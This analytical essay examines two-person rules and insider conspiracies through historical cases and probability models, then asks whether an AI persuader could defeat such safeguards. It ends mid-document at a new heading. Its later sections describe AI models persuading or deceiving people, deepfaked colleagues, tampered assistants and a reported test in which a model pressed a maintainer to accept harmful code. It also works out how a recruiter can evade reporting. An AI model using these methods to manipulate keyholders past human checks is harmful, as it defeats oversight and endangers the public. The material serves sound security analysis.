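The best-known story of a second person preventing a disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot and short of air, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no contact with Moscow. In the popular version, Savitsky decided that war had begun and wanted to fire, and the political officer agreed, but the rules required the consent of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused.

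Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board and described the events decades later. He recalled Savitsky angrily ordering the crew to prepare the torpedo. But Orlov said Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. He was describing a consultation, not a vote of two against one. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov later said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby.

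The accounts agree well enough to make it likely that Arkhipov had a calming influence, but they don't show that a three-person rule prevented a nuclear war. If the popular version is true, the safeguard also depended on luck, because Arkhipov happened to be sailing on that boat. As chief of staff of the submarine brigade, he had more standing with the captain than an ordinary subordinate would have had.

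### Sixty-five years without an unauthorized launch

No unauthorized nuclear launch is ever known to have happened, including in the roughly 65 years since the United States began to fit coded locks in the early 1960s. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is low than one might think.

Suppose that the chance of an unauthorized launch is *p* in every year. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly ask which value of *p* would make such a record only 5 percent likely:

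(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small values of *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 65 years, the limit is 3/65, or about 4.6 percent a year. (The exact solution is 4.5 percent.)

| Yearly risk | Chance of 65 years without a launch |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 4.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The record almost rules out a risk of 10 percent a year but is easily consistent with 1 percent, which would still mean about an even chance of a launch every 70 years. The 4.6 percent figure is only an upper limit, and the true risk could be thousands of times lower. Waiting alone would bring the limit down to 0.1 percent only after 3,000 years without a launch.

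Counting crew-years instead of years does not lower the limit for the whole force. If 100 crews had served throughout the period, they would have built up 6,500 crew-years, and the limit for each crew would be 0.046 percent a year. With 100 crews on duty, the limit for the whole force would still be 4.6 percent a year.

The calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same from year to year, that what happened in one year did not affect the next, and that everyone would know about a launch. The risk has changed, since arsenals have shrunk and the locks have improved. The last assumption seems safe for a missile that hits a city. The calculation also has a survivorship problem, because few people might be left to do it if an unauthorized launch had set off a full-scale nuclear war.

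A clean record also can't show how much the two-person rule helped. As with coups, the risk depends on how often people try and how often they succeed. One attempt per century against a useless rule gives a risk of 1 percent a year, and so do ten attempts a year against a rule that stops 999 out of 1,000. Nobody has published a count of serious attempts.

### The cases nobody hears about

The same gap affects every row of the table of cases. When a colleague says "I can't sign that" and the insider drops the idea, there is no crime to investigate and usually nothing to publish, whereas a successful bank theft reaches the newspapers. Suppose a rule stops 95 of 100 attempts, and the public learns of all five failures but only two of the successes. Anyone who studied the seven known cases would conclude that the rule fails 71 percent of the time.

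Some failures stay hidden too. RAND's researchers began with 97 crimes but dropped 22, mainly because the cases were unsolved or poorly documented, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. Most of those victims were armored-car companies and banks, which feared bad publicity and whose business depends on two-person rules. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, add that nuclear operators may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and that they lack the regular forum for sharing security failures that they have for safety. Other cases can't be classified. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricant from a turbine at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, causing about $200 million of damage, and investigators could not find out who had done it or whether anyone had helped.

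Conspiracies may be especially easy to miss. Ten of the 12 insider conspiracies in RAND's data went on for an extended period, compared with fewer than half of the crimes by lone insiders. Partners can cover for one another and take small amounts for years. If they are never caught, their log entries look the same as those of two people who followed the rule.

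## When one recruiter works on many insiders

Most of the insider conspiracies in RAND's study began among colleagues who gave one another the courage to steal. But a recruiter who targets a whole organization can enlist accomplices who have never met. When several insiders fail because of the same influence, the institution has a common-cause compromise.

The closest precedents are Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, a contractor's bribery of US Navy officers, a secret lodge in Italy, and attacks by Afghan soldiers and police on their foreign allies.

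### Four spies at Los Alamos

During the Second World War the United States designed and built its first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as part of the Manhattan Project. Historians now know of four people there who passed secrets to the Soviet Union:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had already been spying in Britain.
- Theodore Hall, a physicist who turned 19 in October 1944, went to a Soviet trading company in New York that month to find somebody who would take his information.
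- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, joined through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.
- Oscar Seborer, an Army electrical technician, worked through a family friend who was a lawyer for the same trading company.

The four do not seem to have known about one another, and no single person recruited them all. All four had communist sympathies, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Soviet agents told American sympathizers that their government was delaying victory by withholding important information. The same argument could therefore work on many people who had never met.

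The Manhattan Project had almost every safeguard then available. Employees needed clearances and worked in small teams that were told only what their task required. Undercover agents took jobs in the laboratories, and surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. The project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), records over 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. When several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

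These efforts did catch spies elsewhere. In early 1943 agents discovered that employees of the project's Berkeley laboratory were passing information to local communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul. In April 1944 the FBI learned of a Soviet agent with several contacts in the Chicago laboratory. At Los Alamos, the project's agents did not learn of the spying until late summer 1945, after the war. The Berkeley spies were probably easier to find because they passed information through party leaders and a consulate that the government already had reason to watch.

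Limiting what each employee knew protected least against Fuchs, whose work required the broadest knowledge of the four. He belonged to the scientific staff, went to meetings across the laboratory's divisions and knew something about the work of every major group. Seborer knew about the bomb's firing circuit, and Greenglass knew the shapes of its explosive charges. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) disputes a newspaper's claim that Seborer probably knew more than the other three, and concludes that Fuchs did by far the most damage.

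Screening people for communist sympathies would not have separated spies from loyal staff, because many people with such views never spied. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos despite his many communist friends and his donations to communist causes, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves judged him loyal, and nobody has shown that he spied.

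The spying at Los Alamos stopped mainly because the spies left in 1946. Hall lost his clearance that June after the Army found left-wing publications and a joking letter from his sister-in-law about bombs, but it did not suspect him of espionage. Decoded Soviet telegrams later pointed to Fuchs and Hall. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and his courier, Harry Gold, led the FBI to Greenglass. The FBI questioned Hall but never charged him.

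Seborer escaped altogether. According to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), the Navy, his next employer, had doubts about his communist associations but no evidence of spying. He sailed for Europe in July 1951 and ended up in Moscow. The FBI learned what he had done only because the lawyer, Isidore Needleman, confided in an old comrade, Jack Childs, who was an FBI informant. The public learned his name in 2019.

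No colleague at the laboratory exposed any of the four. Gold's arrest exposed Greenglass because both Greenglass and Fuchs had used him, but it did not lead to Hall or Seborer. Keeping accomplices apart makes it harder for them to act together, but it also limits what investigators learn when they catch one.

### Leonard Francis and the Seventh Fleet

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman nicknamed "Fat Leonard", ran a company that supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports with fuel, tugboats and sewage disposal. He bribed officers of the Seventh Fleet, the Navy's force in the western Pacific, for several years before his arrest in 2013. The officers steered business to him and gave him competitors' bids and classified information about ships' port visits. He admitted overbilling the Navy by $35 million.

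The Department of Justice's *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* lists what Francis gave in return, including prostitutes, luxury hotels, Cuban cigars, Spanish suckling pigs and more than $500,000 in cash. He tailored his offers to each person. The reporter Craig Whitlock told Fresh Air, an American radio program, that Francis had a knack for sensing people's weaknesses. He offered some officers sex and others company, and he courted the wives of admirals and commanders.

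It is hard to say how many people he reached. By January 2019, prosecutors had obtained 33 indictments and 22 guilty pleas (USNI News, 2019). Whitlock's *Fat Leonard* reports that nearly 1,000 people came under investigation, including 685 Navy personnel, more than 90 of them admirals. Many had done nothing criminal, but the inquiries stalled hundreds of officers' careers and left the Navy short of people for senior posts. A recruiter who reaches many insiders therefore also does harm by casting suspicion on the rest.

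The Navy had contracting rules, auditors and its own detectives, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS). In 2006 an officer, Dave Schaus, became suspicious of the company's contracts, but Paul Simpkins, a contracting official on Francis's side, warned Francis and had Schaus's position eliminated. NCIS reportedly opened and closed as many as 27 investigations without acting against the company.

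One of the NCIS investigators, John Beliveau, was working for Francis. According to the Department of Justice's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison*, Beliveau regularly searched confidential databases for files on the company. He sent Francis copies of reports that revealed the investigators' next steps and the identities of cooperating witnesses. His searches protected everyone Francis had bribed, unlike Robert Hanssen's searches of the FBI's files, which Hanssen made to protect himself.

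The scheme ended after the authorities noticed Beliveau's leaks. The Department of Justice's *NCIS Agent Pleads Guilty in International Navy Bribery Scandal* reports that before arresting him, they tracked what he took and passed on. They also planted false information that the inquiry had closed. In September 2013 Francis flew to San Diego to meet Navy officers, and agents arrested him there the same day others arrested Beliveau in Virginia.

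Francis then told investigators about hundreds of sailors, from petty officers to admirals. A recruiter who deals personally with every accomplice can betray them all, a weakness the Soviet sources at Los Alamos partly avoided.

### A secret lodge across the Italian state

P2 was an Italian Masonic lodge that the businessman Licio Gelli ran as a secret network. In March 1981 two Milan magistrates investigating a banker sent finance police to search Gelli's office near Arezzo. The police found a list of 962 names, including three serving ministers, more than forty members of parliament, dozens of generals and admirals, and the heads of the intelligence services.

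Many people on the list denied being members, and others had probably joined for contacts and promotion. The list therefore doesn't show how many would have broken the law for Gelli. Some officials did abuse their posts alongside him. Italian courts convicted Gelli and two military intelligence officers of planting false leads in the investigation of the 1980 bombing of Bologna's railway station, which killed 85 people. Another court tried Gelli and other members for political conspiracy and acquitted them.

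Italy had strong safeguards on paper. Its constitution banned secret associations, and the state divided authority among parliament, ministries, courts and several police forces. But the lodge had members in most of these bodies, and its list included the chiefs of the intelligence services, which might have been expected to discover the network.

The magistrates, whom no minister could dismiss, found the list while pursuing a different case. According to Colonel Vincenzo Bianchi, who led the search, the commander of the finance police telephoned during it to say that his own name was on the list and to warn of the damage to the force. Bianchi carried on and sent the papers to Milan. The government published the names in May and fell within days, and parliament dissolved the lodge in 1982. The magistrates and the colonel were the checks that worked, and both could easily have failed if Gelli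 had recruited a few different people.

### Attacks by Afghan soldiers and police

In Afghanistan, some Afghan soldiers and police attacked the foreign troops who trained and fought beside them. The attacks peaked at about 45 in 2012 and killed about 60 coalition troops that year, roughly 15 percent of the coalition's dead. The Afghan forces had about 340,000 members, so assuming one attacker each time, only about one member in 7,500 carried out an attack that year.

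The Taliban claimed many of the attacks, but coalition commanders attributed only about a quarter to infiltration, coercion or other Taliban involvement. They blamed most of the rest on personal quarrels and grievances. Some grievances were widely shared. In February 2012 American soldiers burned copies of the Quran at Bagram air base, apparently by mistake, and Afghan colleagues killed four American troops within days. A single event can therefore give thousands of insiders the same grievance without any recruiter, and each attack may also encourage the next.

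Afghan recruits went through several checks, including fingerprinting and references from village elders. During 2012 the coalition also assigned armed "guardian angels" to guard colleagues working with Afghans, told troops to keep their weapons loaded, and restricted joint operations by small units. The guardian angel was a second person from a different force, so an appeal to Afghan grievances was unlikely to win that person over.

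Attacks fell sharply in 2013. The new precautions probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because the coalition was also withdrawing and its troops had less contact with Afghans. In August 2014 an Afghan soldier killed an American general, Harold Greene, at a training academy. The attacks stopped only when the foreign troops left in 2021. Besides killing people, they had damaged the training effort, because troops who have to guard against their partners cannot train them as closely.

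### How a shared cause weakens a pair

A simple formula shows how much a shared cause matters. Let *p* be the chance that each member of a pair is compromised. Suppose that with probability *c* the second person goes the same way as the first, and that otherwise the second person's outcome is independent. The chance that both fail is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*² = *p*² + *cp*(1 − *p*).

The number *c* is the correlation between the two people. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always go the same way. With *p* = 1 percent and *c* = 0.1, the chance that both fail is

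0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00109,

which is about eleven times the independent figure of 0.0001.

| Correlation | Chance that both fail | In round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00109 | 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

Because failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect. If the first keyholder fails, the second's chance of failing rises from 1 percent to 10.9 percent.

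Correlation also reduces the benefit of better vetting. Halving each person's chance of being compromised cuts the risk for an independent pair to a quarter, but with a correlation of 0.1 it cuts the risk only to about half, from 0.00109 to 0.00052.

Adding people may help even less. Suppose that a shared cause decides the fate of all three keyholders together in one case out of ten, and that they fail independently in the other nine. The chance that all three fail is

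0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01³ = 0.001,

barely lower than for two people. Replacing one member of the pair with someone whom the same influence is less likely to reach would do much more. If that cut the correlation from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk for two people would be 0.0002, a fifth of the risk for the three similar people.

Nobody has measured the correlation for a real workforce, and it would vary with the type of influence. A bribe offered to one clerk may have no effect on the next, while a convincing story about the employer could sway everyone with the same worries.

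### Two hundred employees in a hundred pairs

So far the calculation has followed one pair. A recruiter who approaches everyone needs only one pair to fail, and may have many to choose from. Suppose a recruiter approaches all 200 employees in an organization's sensitive posts with a persuasion rate of 1 percent, meaning that each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to the harmful act, independently of the others.

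The chance that nobody agrees is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. The chance that exactly one person agrees is 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or 27 percent. So the chance that at least two people agree is about 60 percent.

Two compromised employees can defeat a two-person rule only if they work together. If the organization divides its staff into 100 random pairs and never changes them, the chance that at least one pair is wholly compromised is

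1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ = about 1 percent.

When employees are paired at random and the pairs stay fixed, the chance of having two compromised employees at the same lock is 1 percent, even though the chance of having two compromised employees at all is 60 percent.

Many institutions rotate partners instead, so that two people don't become too friendly or settle into bad habits. But rotation also gives two compromised employees more chances to be paired. Suppose exactly two of the 200 employees are compromised. Each has 199 possible partners, so the chance that a random draw pairs them is 1/199. After *n* draws, the chance that they have been paired at least once is 1 − (198/199)ⁿ.

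| How often the pairs change | Chance that the two meet within a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.5% |
| Every three months | 2% |
| Every month | 6% |
| Every week | 23% |
| Every day | 84% |

Daily rotation is therefore dangerous if two compromised employees need only one shift together to do irreversible harm, such as copying a secret. It makes more sense against a theft that takes months of cooperation, because the thieves would seldom be on duty together. Fixed pairs, however, give a compromised employee all year to try to recruit the same partner. Changing partners every few months is a reasonable middle course for many posts.

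The two employees also have to know that they are both compromised. If different outsiders had bribed them, they might share a shift and each follow the rules for fear that the other would report them. A recruiter who has persuaded both can tell them to wait until they are scheduled together.

Rotation also reduces the number of people the recruiter must approach. Suppose that the persuasion rate is 10 percent. With fixed pairs, the recruiter can look for one willing person, then try that person's partner, and start again elsewhere if the partner refuses. On average this takes

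1/0.1² + 1/0.1 = 110 approaches.

With daily rotation, the recruiter needs only two willing people anywhere in the organization. Finding them takes 20 approaches on average, and the recruiter can then wait for the rotation to pair them.

All of this assumes that the pairs are random. If employees can choose their partners or swap shifts, two compromised people can arrange to work together, as Indira Gandhi's guards did. The chance that the organization has a wholly compromised pair then rises from 1 percent to as much as 60 percent, which is the chance that it has at least two compromised employees. A compromised manager who draws up the roster can also put such people together. It is safer to let software draw the pairs at random, reveal them shortly before the shift, and require somebody outside the pair to approve any swap.

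### How long a recruiter can stay hidden

Every approach also carries a risk for the recruiter. The reporting rate is the chance that an insider who is approached recognizes the approach and reports it. If that rate is *r* and people decide independently, the chance that *n* approaches produce no report is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a reporting rate of 5 percent, the figures are:

| Approaches | Chance that nobody reports any of them |
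|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 110 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

A campaign that reaches all 200 employees almost never stays secret, even though 95 percent of them would say nothing. This gives fixed pairs another advantage, because the recruiter has to approach more people. In the example with a persuasion rate of 10 percent, fixed pairs require 110 approaches on average, and a campaign of that size would stay secret about once in 280 attempts. Under daily rotation, 20 approaches suffice, and the campaign would stay secret more than one time in three.

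A recruiter can stop as soon as enough people have agreed, so the number of approaches is not fixed in advance. Each approach can end in agreement, in a report, or in a refusal that the person keeps quiet about. A quiet refusal costs the recruiter only time. If we set those aside, the chance that the next outcome is an agreement rather than a report is *p*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is now the persuasion rate. To get two accomplices before the first report, the recruiter must succeed twice in a row, which has a probability of

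[*p*/(*p* + *r*)]².

This assumes that there are enough people to approach and that one report ends the campaign.

| Persuasion rate | Reporting rate | Chance of two accomplices before the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 50% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 69% |

The result depends only on the ratio between the rate at which people are persuaded and the rate at which they report the recruiter. A recruiter who persuades 1 percent of people is more dangerous than one who persuades 10 percent if hardly anyone would report the first and half the staff would report the second. An institution that cannot make its employees harder to persuade can still protect itself by making them more likely to report recruiters.

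The ratio also determines how much a larger quorum helps. If the reporting rate is five times the persuasion rate, requiring three accomplices instead of two cuts the recruiter's chance from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. If the persuasion rate is four times the reporting rate, the chance falls only from 64 percent to 51 percent.

There are no good figures for either rate among vetted insiders, although experiments with AI persuaders suggest some values for the first. The historical cases show several ways the reporting rate can be lower than a manager expects.

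### Why reports may not come, or may not help

A report protects an institution only if an honest person receives it and acts. If 5 percent of employees report an approach but investigators follow up only one report in five, the effective reporting rate is 1 percent. For a recruiter who persuades 1 percent of the employees he approaches, the chance of getting two accomplices before anyone intervenes then rises from 3 percent to 25 percent. Francis improved his odds in this way by bribing Beliveau. Corrupting an investigator helps a recruiter more than corrupting another ship's captain, so reports should go to at least two people who work for different organizations.

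Even loyal insiders may report late or leave out the most important fact. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told a security officer that an acquaintance had been acting as a go-between for the Soviet Union and employees of the Berkeley laboratory. He at first refused to name the man because he believed he was no longer involved. He named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French literature and a close friend, only after Groves ordered him to. Chevalier now seems unlikely to have passed on any secrets, but the investigators could not have known that while Oppenheimer was protecting him.

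Coworkers sometimes hear clear warnings and don't report them. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. According to Bunn and Sagan, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested Mobley in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

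People sometimes become radical with few visible signs. Bunn and Sagan cite a German analysis of people who went to fight in Syria, which found that many had become radical in less than a year and that 13 percent had shown no signs of it until they arrived there. They also mention Ilyass Boughalab, who passed a security check in 2009 to work at a Belgian nuclear plant and left to fight in Syria in late 2012.

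A careful recruiter can also avoid giving people anything to report. Francis could begin with a dinner, which an officer might accept without suspecting anything, and ask for a favor only after learning what that officer wanted. Suppose that a recruiter talks harmlessly with all 200 employees and makes the real request only to the ten who seem most sympathetic. If each of them has a 20 percent chance of agreeing and a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least two agree and nobody reports is

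0.95¹⁰ − 0.75¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.75⁹ = about 39 percent.

The first term is the chance that nobody reports the recruiter. The other two subtract the cases in which nobody agrees or only one person does. A recruiter who openly asked all 200 people would almost certainly be reported, so most of the danger comes from being able to choose whom to ask. Employees would therefore also need to report the earlier conversations a recruiter uses to make that choice, but most such conversations are innocent, and a rule covering them all would produce many false alarms.

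Reporting recruitment attempts can't help when an insider volunteers. Theodore Hall sought out a Soviet contact himself, so nobody at Los Alamos had turned down an offer they could have reported.

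## Whether the safeguards would withstand an AI persuader

Leonard Francis courted U.S. Navy officers over years of dinners and hotel stays. An AI system can hold hundreds of conversations at once, without anyone seeing the persuader and the officer together. Researchers have recently measured how well such systems persuade members of the public, but no published experiment has tested them on vetted insiders who have dangerous jobs and a lot to lose.

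### How persuasive AI is in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

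The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
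| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments matched the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

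In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

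People who change their opinion may not act on it, but AI models have also persuaded people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

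The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither reliably different from zero. The experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions of the AI, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among people who already did. The AI therefore seems to have been better at getting sympathizers to act than at turning opponents into activists.

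### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tested persuasion on trained insiders who were watched by colleagues and risked dismissal or prison for breaking a serious rule. Signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. The participants had no duty to refuse and nobody to report the conversation to, and a researcher was paying them to keep talking. The 20-point increase in petition signing is therefore probably far larger than the effect of persuasion on insiders asked to help steal a warhead, although a persuader with several months might achieve more than one with seven minutes.

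The results also vary by setting. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence their choices about public policy, investments and food supplements, while a comparison group read information cards that favored one side. The AI was more effective than the cards on three of the four measures for investments. But on supplements, an AI given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on almost every comparison. If the effect changes this much between investments and supplements, we can't assume it carries over to a missile base.

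Some tests do use real employees. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of research on simulated phishing, describes a study of nine fake emails that a large British public organization sent to about 62,000 of its staff. More people clicked when the message seemed to come from someone in authority or demanded urgent action. But people click links quickly, often without thinking, so the study measured carelessness more than willingness to do harm.

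### What an AI persuader changes

A human recruiter usually approaches people one after another, and the first report can end the campaign. An AI could approach every employee of a 200-person organization on the same day and finish most of the conversations before the security office reads the first report.

AI also makes persuasion cheaper, though by less than one might expect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that an AI campaign, which would still have to pay to reach people, would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. That saving matters to a political party, but it would matter little to someone who needs only two keyholders and would care more about having enough patient and fluent recruiters.

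AI may be able to sustain the long relationships that take up a lot of a human recruiter's time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, reports an experiment in which 22 volunteers texted for a week with two strangers, one of whom was an AI posing as a person. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent complied with the AI's request and 18 percent with the human's. With only 22 volunteers, the true gap could be much smaller. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. Still, after a week some volunteers trusted the AI enough to do what it asked.

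AI can also supply fake colleagues. In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was an imitation (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The South China Morning Post reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, or roughly $25.6 million.

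The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a reply to a legislator's question in June 2024, adds that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings. The employee therefore never had a real exchange with anyone. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by text message. Arup later confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

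The employee was rightly suspicious but was persuaded by a group of apparent colleagues. These accounts don't mention a second employee who had to approve the transfers. If there had been one, the fraudsters could have invited both to the same call, and each would have been further reassured by the other's agreement. Missile crews face the same danger from a forged launch order.

Unlike the figures in the Arup video, newer imitations can answer questions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which drew on 34 interviews with scam insiders since mid-2024, found that scammers routinely used synthetic faces or voices, for example by swapping the caller's face for another in brief video calls.

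In the summer of 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI model under test pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused.

### One assistant advising both keyholders

A keyholder who is unsure about a step may ask an AI assistant, and the partner may ask the same one. A single error or hidden instruction could then mislead both. Like nurses in a primed check, they would agree because one source had told both of them the answer. No recruiter would have approached either of them, so they would have nothing to report.

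Many officials already share an assistant. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). It offered only Google's Gemini when it launched in December 2025. The Pentagon has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which lets people get a "first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force's Personnel Center (*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Most users are presumably doing office work, not making decisions about weapons.

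Three opinions from AI models are worth less than three independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is worth

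3/(1 + 2*ρ*)

independent forecasts. For the AI models this comes to 1.2. For people with a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.1.

Spiro used models that are now old, but the problem probably extends beyond them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

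Somebody could also tamper with an assistant. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which was easy to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler version on 3,160 American voters. Every participant received an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the assistants began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

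After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question, the hidden persuasion changed about 1 answer in 100, which could have been chance, while the open conversation changed 21 in 100. Four in ten participants with the slanted assistant never saw an argument about basic income. The others may have seen too few, though people whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to argue were no more persuaded. Participants were also slightly more likely to call the slanted assistant biased, and less willing to keep using it.

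This is more reassuring about an assistant that tries to change people's politics than about one that gives a technician a wrong answer, because a technician who asks whether a part is safe to remove wants an answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant argued against experts' recommendations on everyday decisions. The results suggest that people are more likely to defer to the assistant than to the expert. Expertise may offer some protection. Spiro found no detectable sign that experienced forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

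An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, argues that an intelligence agency that lets AI shape its analysis has to check both whether the model is accurate and whether it is doing the job the agency thinks it is doing.

### Why some people expect the safeguards to fail

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and in 2021 a system built for debating could not match professional debaters. Five years later, AI beat world champions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the new results that AI can "decisively out-persuade humans" in text (Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*). If AI keeps getting more persuasive, a safeguard that works this year may not work in five years.

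The experiments may also understate what AI can already do, because ethical researchers limit how much their systems lie and a real attacker would not. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026) compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the first, OpenAI's contractors rated arguments by its model GPT-4o as better than about 78 percent of the human ones. In the second, which was widely criticized as unethical, researchers from Zurich secretly posted arguments by the same model on the forum itself. The model invented personal histories, and its accounts outperformed about 98 percent of users.

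*Love, Lies, and Language Models* predicts that criminals will eventually automate entire romance scams, since low-level workers following scripts already do most of the work. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, expect organizations to need protection against AI systems with trusted access, especially ones that outsiders have subverted. Such a system could already be advising both of the people whose approval a two-person rule requires.

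The best argument that an AI persuader could defeat these safeguards is that an effect that is tiny on average could still be strong for a few people. A political campaign has to sway many voters a little, but someone trying to get past a two-person rule only has to persuade two people at the same lock.

### Why others expect them to hold

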